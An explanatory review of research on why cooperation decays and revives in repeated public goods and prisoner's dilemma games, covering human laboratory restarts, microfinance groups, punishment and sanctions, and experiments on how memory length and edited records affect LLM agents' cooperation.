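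Expectations also rose in fixed groups. Before round 10, players in these groups predicted that their groupmates would contribute 3.4 tokens on average. The actual average in that round was 2.5, yet after the announcement the players predicted 4.3. In changing groups, the average prediction stayed at 3.8. The size of the rise is uncertain because asking for predictions seems to have changed behaviour. In fixed groups, the first restart raised contributions by 4.5 tokens when players were not asked for predictions and by only 1.3 when they were, perhaps because being asked made them think harder about the incentives.

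A restart can only revive cooperation that has declined. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, three of the four treatments showed a restart effect. The fourth, in which groups faced elimination, did not; contributions there had stayed above 80 per cent throughout the first ten rounds.

### Three explanations of the decline

Whether a restart should help depends on why contributions fell. One explanation is that most people will contribute if others do, but not quite as much as the others. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) asked 140 students in Zurich how much of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. About 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did, and 23 per cent would contribute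 nothing whatever the others gave. The same students played ten rounds in changing groups and predicted what the others would contribute. On average, they only partly matched the contributions of others, and they moved their predictions part of the way towards what they had just seen.

Those two habits are enough to make contributions decline, even when nobody is a free rider. Suppose everyone contributes 80 per cent of what they expect from the others, then moves that expectation halfway towards what the others actually did. If they all start by expecting 10 tokens, they contribute 8. They then expect 9 and contribute 7.2, and by the tenth round they contribute about 3. If a restart puts expectations back to 10, contributions return to 8 and then decline in the same way.

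A rival explanation is that many people start out confused about which choice earns them more and learn by watching their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and West tested this in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using data from 237 published public goods games. Contributions fell faster in games where players had more influence over their own payoffs, which makes it easier to notice that contributing costs money. In experiments reported in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people also learned to choose what earned them more when their groupmates were computer players that chose at random, which disappointment with other people could not explain. But such learning should survive a restart, so explaining the jump in contributions requires a further assumption, such as that a new beginning revives the original confusion.

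A third possibility is that selfish players contribute early in the game to get others to contribute more later. Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, model this in a group that contains both selfish players and reciprocators, who respond to what others have contributed. As the end approaches, the selfish players have less time to benefit from the reciprocators' contributions, so they cut back and the reciprocators follow.

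Their experiments used the payoffs of Fehr and Gächter's game, in which each of the four players gets back 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. Contributing a token therefore costs a player 0.6 tokens, which the player recovers only if the others together add at least 1.5 extra tokens in later rounds. In restarted games, when the others' average first-round contribution was one token higher, a player contributed 0.73 tokens more in the second round. One player's extra token raises that average by a third of a token for each of the three groupmates, so together they contribute about 0.73 tokens more. If the effect continued at that size, this rough calculation suggests that contributing the extra token would pay off with three more rounds to play, but not with two. A restart that adds ten rounds would therefore make it worthwhile again.

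Experienced players behaved much as this model predicts. After each ten-round game, a group had a 25 per cent chance of staying together for another. In the later games of one session, all 16 players whose groups stayed together contributed nothing in the last round before the restart, then an average of 10.9 tokens in the first round after it. In another session, Ambrus and Pathak asked players to forecast contributions. Before a restarted game, 69 per cent of the experienced players predicted that contributions would be zero by the tenth round, but these players began by contributing more than half their tokens on average.

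The model's predictions are less accurate when groups change every round. A selfish player then gains nothing by encouraging groupmates, so the model predicts no contributions. But Andreoni's changing groups contributed about half their tokens at first and still contributed 12.2 in the last round. Andreoni also notes that contributions had declined in earlier experiments whose players did not know how long the game would last, so a known and approaching end can't be the whole reason for the decline.

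### Hidden contributions and computer partners

A more recent experiment reproduced the restart effect, then varied the conditions to find its cause. In one version, groupmates could not see each other's contributions, so no player could influence the others. In another, people knew their groupmates were computers programmed to replicate human decisions. The table compares the results with what each explanation predicts.

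| | Ordinary restart | Contributions hidden | Known computer partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | jump if expectations rise | jump only if players still expect others to contribute | no jump |
| Learning from payoffs | no jump unless confusion returns | same as an ordinary restart | same as an ordinary restart |
| Strategic investment | jump | no jump | no jump unless players think the programs will respond |
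| **Result** | **jump** | **no jump** | **jump** |

The result with hidden contributions is strong evidence that unconditional altruism does not cause the jump, because someone who simply wants to help groupmates can do so just as well unseen. The result with computers is harder to explain by strategy, because contributing to a group of programs helps nobody and earns nothing later unless the programs respond. One interpretation is that self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs together produce the whole effect.

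But this does not rule out conditional cooperation. Hiding contributions removes the chance to influence others, but it also gives each player a reason to expect less from them, which would lead a conditional cooperator to contribute less. The jump with computers may come from a habit players formed with people, such as starting any new venture generously, and now apply where it makes no sense. They may be less confused when their partners are human. The experiment also concerns the jump at a restart, so it provides little evidence about why anyone contributes in the first round of a first game.

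Researchers still dispute how many players are confused. Wang and colleagues ran two experiments in which players had to pass a quiz on the incentives before starting, and counted only 2.5 to 4 per cent of them as misunderstanding the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that in one of these experiments, 74 per cent of those who had passed the quiz gave a wrong answer to a comprehension question from earlier research. This is also a problem for Fischbacher and Gächter, who took correct answers to ten control questions as proof that their participants understood the game.

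### Restarts over five years

Laboratory restarts happen within an hour or two, but *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. A typical group had five members who repaid a joint loan in monthly instalments. If the group did not repay in full, every member lost access to further credit, so each had an incentive to pay a little less and let the others make up the difference. Groups that repaid well could take another loan, usually with nearly the same members. Before the new loan began, staff reminded members of their obligations to one another.

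Cooperation fell during each loan and rebounded at the start of the next. Among groups that continued, the share of the scheduled amount paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.24 points at a restart. The rebound grew with each new loan, but the decline that followed became faster. Among the 197 groups that received five loans, each additional loan steepened the decline by about 0.8 points a month. Some of this may be due to selection, because these groups had to do well on their first four loans to get a fifth, but could be included however they did on the fifth.

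Sabin and colleagues argue that neither learning nor strategy explains the pattern. Borrowers with years of experience already knew the rules, and the lender set no limit on the number of loans, so there was no known last round. Repaying most of a loan and then stopping was also a poor strategy, because it wasted the group's earlier effort. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described members who became "relaxed" or "tired of paying". The researchers therefore attribute the decline to fading motivation, which a new loan and a reminder temporarily revive.

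Unlike a laboratory restart, a new loan also gives the borrowers cash. To reduce the influence of their ability to pay, Sabin and colleagues looked separately at how promptly groups made any payment, however small. This measure followed the same pattern, rising by an average of 2.87 points at a restart. Still, fresh cash may make even a small payment easier, and the study cannot separate the effect of the new beginning from that of the reminder.

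### A restart with a message from the leader

Researchers in Barcelona tested what could make a revival last. They divided 208 people, mostly students, into 52 groups of four and gave each group a randomly chosen leader. In every round, each player had 40 tokens, and each token put into a shared pot returned half a token to every member. The leader contributed first, and the three followers saw the amount before choosing their own. The groups played 36 rounds in three parts of twelve. Everyone knew from the start that there would be three parts, so they expected the restarts.

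Fifteen groups started parts 2 and 3 with no intervention. Thirteen groups first read an expert text explaining that contributions had declined in earlier sessions because followers tended to contribute less than others had before them. The text also included a summary of Fischbacher and Gächter's account of why this happens, and advice that followers contribute at least as much as their leader. In another twelve groups, the leader wrote a message to the followers, who could not reply. The last twelve groups had both the expert text and the leader's message. The table gives average contributions out of 40 and the jump from the last round of one part to the first round of the next.

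| Added to the restart | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | First jump | Second jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.3 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Explanation and advice | 17.9 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 |
| Leader's message | 19.6 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 21.9 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

In the first round after the restart, the expert text worked about as well as the message. Over the twelve rounds of each part, however, it did no better than a plain restart. Contributions in the groups with a message also declined during part 2, but from a higher level. After the second message, contributions held up until the last two rounds. Adding the expert text to the message did not improve the results further.

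The leader's message mainly changed what the followers did. After plain restarts, leaders kept contributing about 22 tokens, but this was not enough to restore their followers' contributions, which fell from an average of 18.4 in part 1 to 13.9 in part 3. Everyone draws the same amount from the pot, so the leaders, who put in more, earned about 50 tokens a round in part 3 while their followers earned about 58. With messages, leaders contributed 30.6 tokens and earned about 68, while followers contributed 28.9 and earned about 70. If nobody in a group contributes, each member earns 40.

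The leader's message and the expert explanation had much of the same content, so it is unclear why only the message succeeded. Ten of the twelve leaders suggested how much to contribute, and most stressed that everyone would gain. The expert text may have undermined its own advice by telling people that followers usually undercut others, which gave them a reason to expect this from their own groupmates. It also described people in general, whereas the leader wrote about this group and its past. Followers could quickly check the leader's good faith by looking at the leader's next contribution, but AI agents can't always check each other's messages this way.

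The tone of the leaders' messages may also have mattered. Half of the leaders who had not seen the expert text appealed to fairness in their first message, compared with two of the eleven leaders who had seen it and whose first messages were recorded. Before part 3, half of the leaders without the text praised their followers, compared with two of the twelve with it. Some leaders also announced that they would play tit for tat or stop contributing for good if the others did not cooperate. A dozen leaders in each treatment is too few to tell which of these elements mattered.

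The message had a clear advantage over the explanation in the average levels of parts 2 and 3, but the difference between the two in the change from part 1 to part 2 was not statistically significant. The groups had also declined only partway, averaging about half the maximum over part 1, so a message might achieve less after a complete collapse. Because every message came with a restart, the experiment does not show whether a leader could have revived cooperation just as well in the middle of a part.

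### What a restart changes

A restart gives the players more time together and often raises what they expect of each other, but it doesn't change the incentive to defect. In Andreoni's game, a token in the pot returned half a cent to its contributor and a token kept was worth a whole cent, in both round 10 and round 11. The added time also runs out eventually. Higher expectations last only if contributions meet them, and conditional cooperators who give slightly less than they expect from others will lower them again. The leaders' messages did better because followers came closer to matching their leaders' contributions, which slowed this decline.

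The added time matters only if the players could foresee the game's end. When the continuation probability is fixed, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same. Announcing a new game on the same terms therefore doesn't lengthen the players' future, so any benefit must come from changing what the players expect of each other. Many experiments with language-model agents use games of this kind. An experimenter could announce a new game and either keep or delete the agents' record of past play, to test whether the announcement alone raises cooperation.

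## Does clearing an AI agent's memory help it cooperate again?

People who restart a public goods game still remember the last one. A language-model agent with fixed weights has no record of past rounds except the text in its prompt, which an operator can shorten, delete or replace with a false record. Deleting it removes mentions of past defections that might lead the agent to defect again. But the partner stays the same, and the agent loses the evidence it needs to tell a partner that reciprocates from one that always defects.

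### Shortening, clearing and switching off memory

Suppose two agents each defect if their record contains a defection by the partner, and otherwise cooperate. After a long run of mutual defection, the operator cuts both records to the last two rounds. Both agents keep defecting, because those rounds contain defections too. If the operator instead deletes both records, both agents cooperate, and they keep cooperating because their new records contain no defections. If the operator deletes only one agent's record, that agent cooperates once, sees its partner defect, and goes back to defecting.

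A short memory window is more useful once cooperation has restarted. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent that sees only the last two rounds sees no defections, while an agent that sees the last 80 may still see 78.

After a single deletion, the record fills up again and the agents can respond to each other. But an agent whose memory is switched off for good never sees a record, so it can't reward cooperation or punish defection. A partner that cares only about points therefore has no reason to cooperate with it.

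### What longer records do to cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) played four games against copies of themselves. The history window, which is the number of past rounds a model could see, ranged from 0 to 80. Each game ran for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers repeated every combination of model, game and history window three times.

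Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. A third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2, so each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, two cooperators earn 10 points each and two defectors earn 4 each, but one of the two players can earn 20 by defecting when the other cooperates.

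The table shows how often agents cooperated in eight of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No record | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 82% | 97% | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
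| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer windows lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. In 11 of those, cooperation with an 80-round window was less than half its level with a two-round window, but some of the other declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's three points in the trust game. In the remaining ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent at every window from two rounds up. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they could see at least one round. GPT-OSS-120B's results show that whether a long record lowers cooperation depends on the game as well as the model.

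The agents' written reasoning suggests how a long record can block recovery. In the public goods game, one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a 20-round window set itself the rule "Only switch to A0 if both opponents play A0 together", where A0 means contributing. If all three players follow this rule, none will be the first to contribute again. In the trust game, a Gemma agent that saw two rounds decided to cooperate to break a run of defections, while one that saw 80 rounds decided to keep copying its partner's defections. The researchers picked these passages as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reasoning was.

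Average cooperation over 500 rounds can be high because cooperation rarely broke down or because it recovered quickly, and the published averages do not separate the two. Each agent also kept the same memory window throughout, so the results do not show whether shortening it after a collapse would help. They are therefore better evidence about preventing a collapse than about recovering from one.

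### Testing what causes the decline

A long record might reduce cooperation because of what is in it, or because models handle long prompts badly. To tell which, the researchers kept the prompt at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced most of the real rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated, leaving only the most recent rounds real. The table compares the results with those from a real 80-round record and an ordinary two-round window.

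| Model | 80 real rounds | Only the last 2 rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 60 invented, 20 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 51% | 84% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 51% | 97% | 54% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 45% | 88% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 38% | 45% | 30% |

Since the prompts were equally long, length alone can't explain the low cooperation with real records. Compared with only leaving out old rounds, as in the two-round window, adding invented cooperation raised the cooperation rate by more than 30 points for three of the models, but by only about 8 for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B. In the traveller's dilemma, the researchers also tried invented records that mixed defection with cooperation. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3 per cent of the time with the mixed records and 42 per cent with purely cooperative ones.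 The two Llama models almost always cooperated with either. The agents had the invented records throughout the game, so this test doesn't show whether a false history could revive cooperation that had already collapsed.

When the agents belong to different owners, clearing one side's memory is more realistic than clearing both. The researchers approximated this by pairing an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory agent cooperated more than its partner with all five models tested, by 10 to 28 points. But it cooperated less than agents in pairs where both had short memories, except with Mistral-7B. The short-memory agent always played the same role, and the two roles have different payoffs, so some of the gap between partners may come from the payoffs.

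In the three-player public goods game, each player starts a round with 1 point, and each contributed point returns half a point to everyone. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent had a short memory and its two partners had long ones, the short-memory agent contributed in 38 per cent of rounds and its partners in 5 per cent. The short-memory agent earned about 0.86 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while its partners earned about 1.19. Groups of Llama-4-Scout agents, by contrast, cooperated more when some members had long memories. They contributed 83 per cent of the time when all three agents had short memories, and about 90 per cent when one or two had long ones.

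The researchers also told agents to give only their action, without written reasoning. With a window of 80 rounds, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game from 7 to 100 per cent. Cooperation at that window was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, the same in seven and lower in four, so written reasoning often makes the decline worse. Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite effect in the public goods game, contributing in 53 per cent of rounds with reasoning and in none without it. Written reasoning can't be the only cause of the decline, because GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell without it, from 97 per cent with a two-round window to 25 per cent with an 80-round one.

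Word counts from the models' reasoning suggest a more specific explanation. As windows grew from two to 80 rounds, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, by 57 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as frequent. To test whether thinking about the future protects cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round window, its contributions rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. Cooperation also rose in the games it had not trained on, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma.

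The researchers selected the passages for their style of reasoning, not for the action chosen, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. The model's partners were copies of itself, so it never faced one that kept defecting. An agent that cooperates regardless of its record would do equally well in this test, but an exploiter could take advantage of it in every round.

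### Memory length in people and in a population of agents

Experimenters can't erase people's memories, but they can prevent people from linking a memory to a partner. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, divided 368 students into groups of eight, who played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs that changed every round. The screen showed each player what that player and their current partner had done in their most recent meetings, and the number of meetings shown ranged from none to four. When none were shown, cooperation fell to about 10 per cent. Over the second half of the game, cooperation was highest, at about 60 per cent, among players who saw two past meetings, and significantly lower among those who saw four.

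Ma and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. A longer record made established cooperation more stable, but past defections influenced players more than past cooperation did. In their model, a player who sees L past meetings, in c of which the partner cooperated, cooperates with probability

(c/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.30^L).

If the partner always cooperated, this gives about 70 per cent with one remembered meeting, 91 per cent with two and 99 per cent with four. If the partner cooperated half the time, the figures are 80 per cent with two meetings and 76 per cent with four. The researchers fitted the two constants to overall cooperation rates, so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than measure individual choices.

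The formula gives zero if the partner has only defected, but some people returned to cooperation after seeing such a history. They were significantly more likely to do so when they saw one past meeting than when they saw two, three or four. This is direct evidence that a shorter record can help people recover, although those who saw only one meeting were also the most likely to break off cooperation that was going well. The best record length for recovering from a collapse may therefore be shorter than the best length for preventing one.

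Populations can behave differently because agents may also choose whom they deal with. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated two-dimensional space, where they moved around and played a prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Each agent was assigned scores for five personality traits. Average cooperation was 90 per cent when agents had no record of past encounters, 26 per cent when they saw the last encounter with each neighbour, and 8 per cent when they saw the last three. Without assigned personalities, cooperation fell less steeply, from 96 to 51 per cent.

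Having no record was best for cooperation in this study but usually worst in *The Memory Curse*, probably because Hishiki and colleagues always showed agents what their neighbours were currently doing. Even an agent without a record could respond to a defector or move away from one, so its situation was closer to remembering one round than to remembering nothing. Cooperation also recovered repeatedly in populations that remembered one encounter, as clusters of cooperators formed, broke up and formed again. Agents that remembered three encounters scattered and mostly defected until the end.

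### Deleting records after a collapse

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues changed agents' records mid-game. Four models from OpenAI and Google played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers deleted the program's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. Half of the agents never saw a record, and the last column of the table covers only the agents that did.

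| Change to the record | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points | Change among agents with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 | −10.0 |
| Partner's defections deleted | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Last three rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 | −7.0 |
| Last seven rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 | −9.2 |

Deleting material from the agents' record never restored cooperation. Monoli and colleagues conclude that by round 14 the agents had settled into a pattern of defection that continued after the evidence for it was gone. But cooperation fell by about as much when nothing was deleted, so the deletions can't have caused most of the decline. Among agents with a record, the decline was largest in the group whose record was left intact. That difference may be due to chance, because agents without a record had nothing to delete, yet their declines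 still ranged from 0.7 to 6.0 points across treatments.

Much of the apparent decline comes from the opening round, when the record was still empty and every agent with a record cooperated. Nearly all of them defected in the next round. The opening round adds about 7 percentage points to their average cooperation rate of 17 per cent for the first 14 rounds. Without it, they cooperated about 10 per cent of the time before the cuts and 9 per cent afterwards.

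The larger problem is that the partner was a program that always defects, and an agent playing against it does well to keep defecting. When the record was cut to the last three or seven rounds, the agent still saw only defections from its partner. Even deleting the whole record could have produced at most a brief return to cooperation before the program's next defection. The experiment shows that editing one side's record doesn't produce lasting cooperation with a partner that never cooperates. It provides no evidence about a partner that would have cooperated in return.

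An operator may need to delete an agent's own notes as well as the record of its partner's defections. An agent that has noted that its partner can't be trusted may go on defecting after that record is gone. Half of the agents wrote reflections on the game, and these stayed in the prompt when the researchers deleted the partner's defections. Cooperation then fell by 9.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 0.8 among those that didn't. The evidence is weak, though, because cooperation also fell more among reflective agents when their records were left alone, by 7.8 points compared with 2.9.

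A fairer test would use two agents that are both able to cooperate and let them fall into mutual defection. The experimenter could then clear one record, both records or neither, with and without the agents' own notes. There is some reason to expect that clearing both would help, since every agent that faced an empty record in the opening round cooperated. But that cooperation might not last, because whatever caused the first collapse could cause a second.

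### When a clean record hides an exploiter

A tit-for-tat agent whose record is cleared loses one point against a permanent defector, just as it would at the start of a new game. If the partner also starts afresh and cooperates, each of them gains 2 points a round over mutual defection for as long as the cooperation lasts. A single deletion is therefore a small risk when there is a reasonable chance that the partner will respond.

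Regular deletions are riskier because a partner can plan around them. Suppose the operator clears a tit-for-tat agent's record after every tenth round. A partner that knows this can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns it 32 points, two more than steady cooperation would. The tit-for-tat agent earns 27 and starts the next ten rounds with no record of the defection. If both agents know the schedule and both have their records cleared, the tenth round works like a known last round, and the argument for defecting in it then applies to each earlier round in turn.

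False records can do more damage than missing ones. An empty record gives an agent no information about its partner, but 78 invented rounds of cooperation give it a reason to trust a partner that may have defected in all 78. The agent then loses another point each time it cooperates with a defector. Other agents can also be harmed if they use the same record to choose partners. Once agents learn that operators rewrite histories, even a truthful good record becomes weaker evidence, and cooperation between strangers depends on such evidence.

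Deleting memories selectively may avoid some of these problems. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that worked alone and looked up their own past solutions to similar tasks. The agents tended to repeat what they found, including the mistakes. One that answered questions about medical records got 13 per cent right when it stored everything it had done, and 39 per cent when it stored only correct solutions. Xiong and colleagues had the right answers to check against, but an operator who reads a log of defections often can't tell which were deliberate.

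Some cases are clearer, such as when the program could not read an answer and counted it as a defection. The operator could delete that entry, or replace it with a note that the failure was technical and has since been fixed. A note would remove the reason to retaliate without hiding what happened. For defections with no known cause, the operator could shorten the history the agent sees but keep the full log outside the prompt. The operator could then check the log for partners that defect again after every fresh start.

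## Can punishment or new rules bring cooperation back?

An agent can gain as much by defecting after its record is cleared as it could before. Punishment is meant to make the agent lose more by defecting than it gains.

In Fehr and Gächter's four-player game, each token in the pot returns 0.4 to everyone, so a player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If players can punish each other after each round, and each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, cancelling that gain costs the group 4 tokens. This is worth paying if it makes the free rider contribute, because one free rider in a group where everyone else contributes fully costs each of the others 8 tokens a round. But each of them gets those 8 tokens back whoever pays for the punishment, so each would rather someone else paid.

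The problem is worse after a collapse. A lone contributor among three free riders earns only 8 tokens, and punishing all three enough to cancel their gains would cost 12. If all three started contributing, the lone contributor's income would rise to 32 tokens a round, but all three would have to respond to a single punisher. By contrast, a threat costs nothing if everybody believes it, because nobody has to carry it out.

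### Punishment after contributions have decayed

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players saw what each groupmate had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's income from that round. The punisher paid on a rising scale, with one point costing 1 token, three costing 4 and ten costing 30. A lone free rider earned 44 tokens, so three points took away 13.2, slightly more than the 12 gained by free riding. Three groupmates could impose that penalty together by giving one point each, at only 1 token apiece.

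Each of the 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and learned about the second ten only after finishing the first. Some stayed in the same group, while others changed groups every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | Last round of first game | Average in second game | Last round of second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment introduced, fixed groups | 3.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
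| Punishment introduced, changing groups | 2.0 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| Punishment withdrawn, fixed groups | 18.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Punishment withdrawn, changing groups | 12.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

In the first row, cooperation recovered almost fully after it had nearly disappeared. In one of the six groups, all four players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. Only one group stayed far below full contributions. Starting a new game may itself have raised contributions at first, but after a restart without punishment they decline again, and here they did not.

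Contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, before anyone had paid a fine, so the threat alone had some effect. Fines then reinforced that effect. In the fixed groups, players fined for contributing less than the maximum raised their contribution in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the changing groups, they did so in 78 per cent of cases, by an average of 3.8 tokens.

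In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. According to Fehr and Gächter, punishment raised earnings from the fourth round onwards in fixed groups, but only in the last two rounds in groups whose membership changed. By the tenth round, the advantage was about 20 per cent in fixed groups and 10 per cent in changing ones. The groups without punishment were still contributing fairly well in the early rounds, so a group that has already collapsed has less to lose by introducing it.

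The recovery lasted only as long as the threat of punishment. When punishment ended, contributions fell immediately and kept falling. The earlier rounds with punishment seem to have had no lasting benefit. Fixed groups that had just played ten of them averaged 7.4 tokens without punishment, compared with 7.6 for groups that had never had it.

### When punishment fails

Fehr and Gächter's players mostly punished people who contributed less than average, but that is less common in some other places. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a similar game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. In Boston, students almost exclusively punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some other cities, including Muscat and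 Athens, students also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more.

When participants could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the maximum in the least cooperative city to 90 per cent in the most cooperative. Cities with more punishment of contributors had lower contributions, and free riders there responded less to being fined. Raising a contribution gives little protection if high contributors get fined too. Revenge was part of the reason contributors were punished, since people who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of contributors in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

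Punishment could start a feud in a group where cooperation has collapsed, because the few remaining contributors are the most likely to punish, and the free riders who outnumber them can retaliate. Operators of AI agents could prevent this by allowing fines only for contributions below a set level, a rule that is easier to enforce in software than among people.

Mistakes about who defected also make punishment less useful. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) studied long public goods games with punishments of different severity. When players could see contributions accurately, harsher punishment raised both contributions and earnings after the cost of punishing. When players had imperfect information about contributions, ordinary punishment reduced earnings even in the long run, and very severe punishment only returned earnings to about what they were without punishment. AI agents face the same problem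 because their technical failures can look like defections.

Longer games give a group more time to recover the early costs of punishment. In 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of ten and 50 rounds in groups of three and found that punishment clearly raised earnings in the longer ones. They explained that the costs "become negligible and are outweighed by the increased gains from cooperation", as quoted in Reason. The same year, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported a less favourable result for pairs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The option to pay 1 unit to take 4 from a partner increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most tended to punish least. In a pair, a player can already penalise the partner by withholding cooperation, so a separate fine adds less than it does in a group.

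### Paying the punishers

If nobody wants to bear the cost of punishment, an obvious solution is to pay someone to do it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested this with a simpler game. One player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first player, regardless of that choice.

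In an experiment with 668 people, sharing declined over the first four rounds, which had no punisher. Punishers then joined for eight rounds. They received five cents per fine in four of those rounds and nothing in the other four. Unpaid punishers stopped the decline but did not reverse it. With paid punishers, sharing fell further.

The fines themselves do not explain this, because they gave people slightly more reason to share when the punisher was paid. Paid punishers fined 72 per cent of people who kept the money and 23 per cent of those who shared it, compared with 51 and 8 per cent for unpaid ones. With a $10 fine, sharing would therefore have reduced a player's expected fine by $4.90 with paid punishers and by $4.30 with unpaid ones. Yet people shared less from the first round with a paid punisher, before they had experienced any fines. Alam and Rai argue that a fine from a paid punisher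 no longer clearly expresses disapproval, so people doubt that good behaviour will protect them.

Good experiences did little to remove that doubt. In another experiment, with 994 people, a program fined everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared it. Over eight rounds, sharing rose with both kinds of punisher, but the gap between them did not narrow. The gap nearly disappeared when the instructions included a rule that punishers could fine only people who kept everything.

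People do not seem to anticipate the problem. When players who stood to receive a share were asked to choose the conditions that would earn them the most, 42.5 per cent chose a paid punisher, 24.5 per cent an unpaid one and 33 per cent none. Choosing a paid punisher with severe fines reduced their earnings by about 20 per cent compared with no punisher. An operator that rewards a monitoring agent for every violation it reports could create the same doubt among the agents it monitors, although these experiments tested only people.

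### Choosing to join a group with sanctions

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided whether punishment was available. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, people chose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without, so they could leave a failing group without having to reform it. Many preferred the group without sanctions at first but moved later. By the end, about 93 per cent were in the group with sanctions, and contributions there were close to the maximum.

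*Corrupted by Reasoning* ran a similar experiment with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and then contributed up to 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the agent being punished. The agents saw the past five rounds but could not recognise one another from round to round. The table compares some of the models with the people in the earlier experiment.

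| Player | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama's agents cooperated about as well as people but rarely punished. They mostly used rewards, which move tokens between players without destroying any. However, rewards have to continue every round, whereas a believable threat of punishment uses no tokens. The agents also never met a persistent free rider, so it is unclear whether they would have punished one.

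The o1-mini agents did the opposite of what people did. They left the group with sanctions, and their contributions fell to nothing, although they could have gone back in any round. One of them reasoned that it should contribute nothing because nothing in the group without sanctions enforced cooperation. Joining the group with sanctions was not enough either, since the o3-mini agents always chose it but kept contributing about half their tokens.

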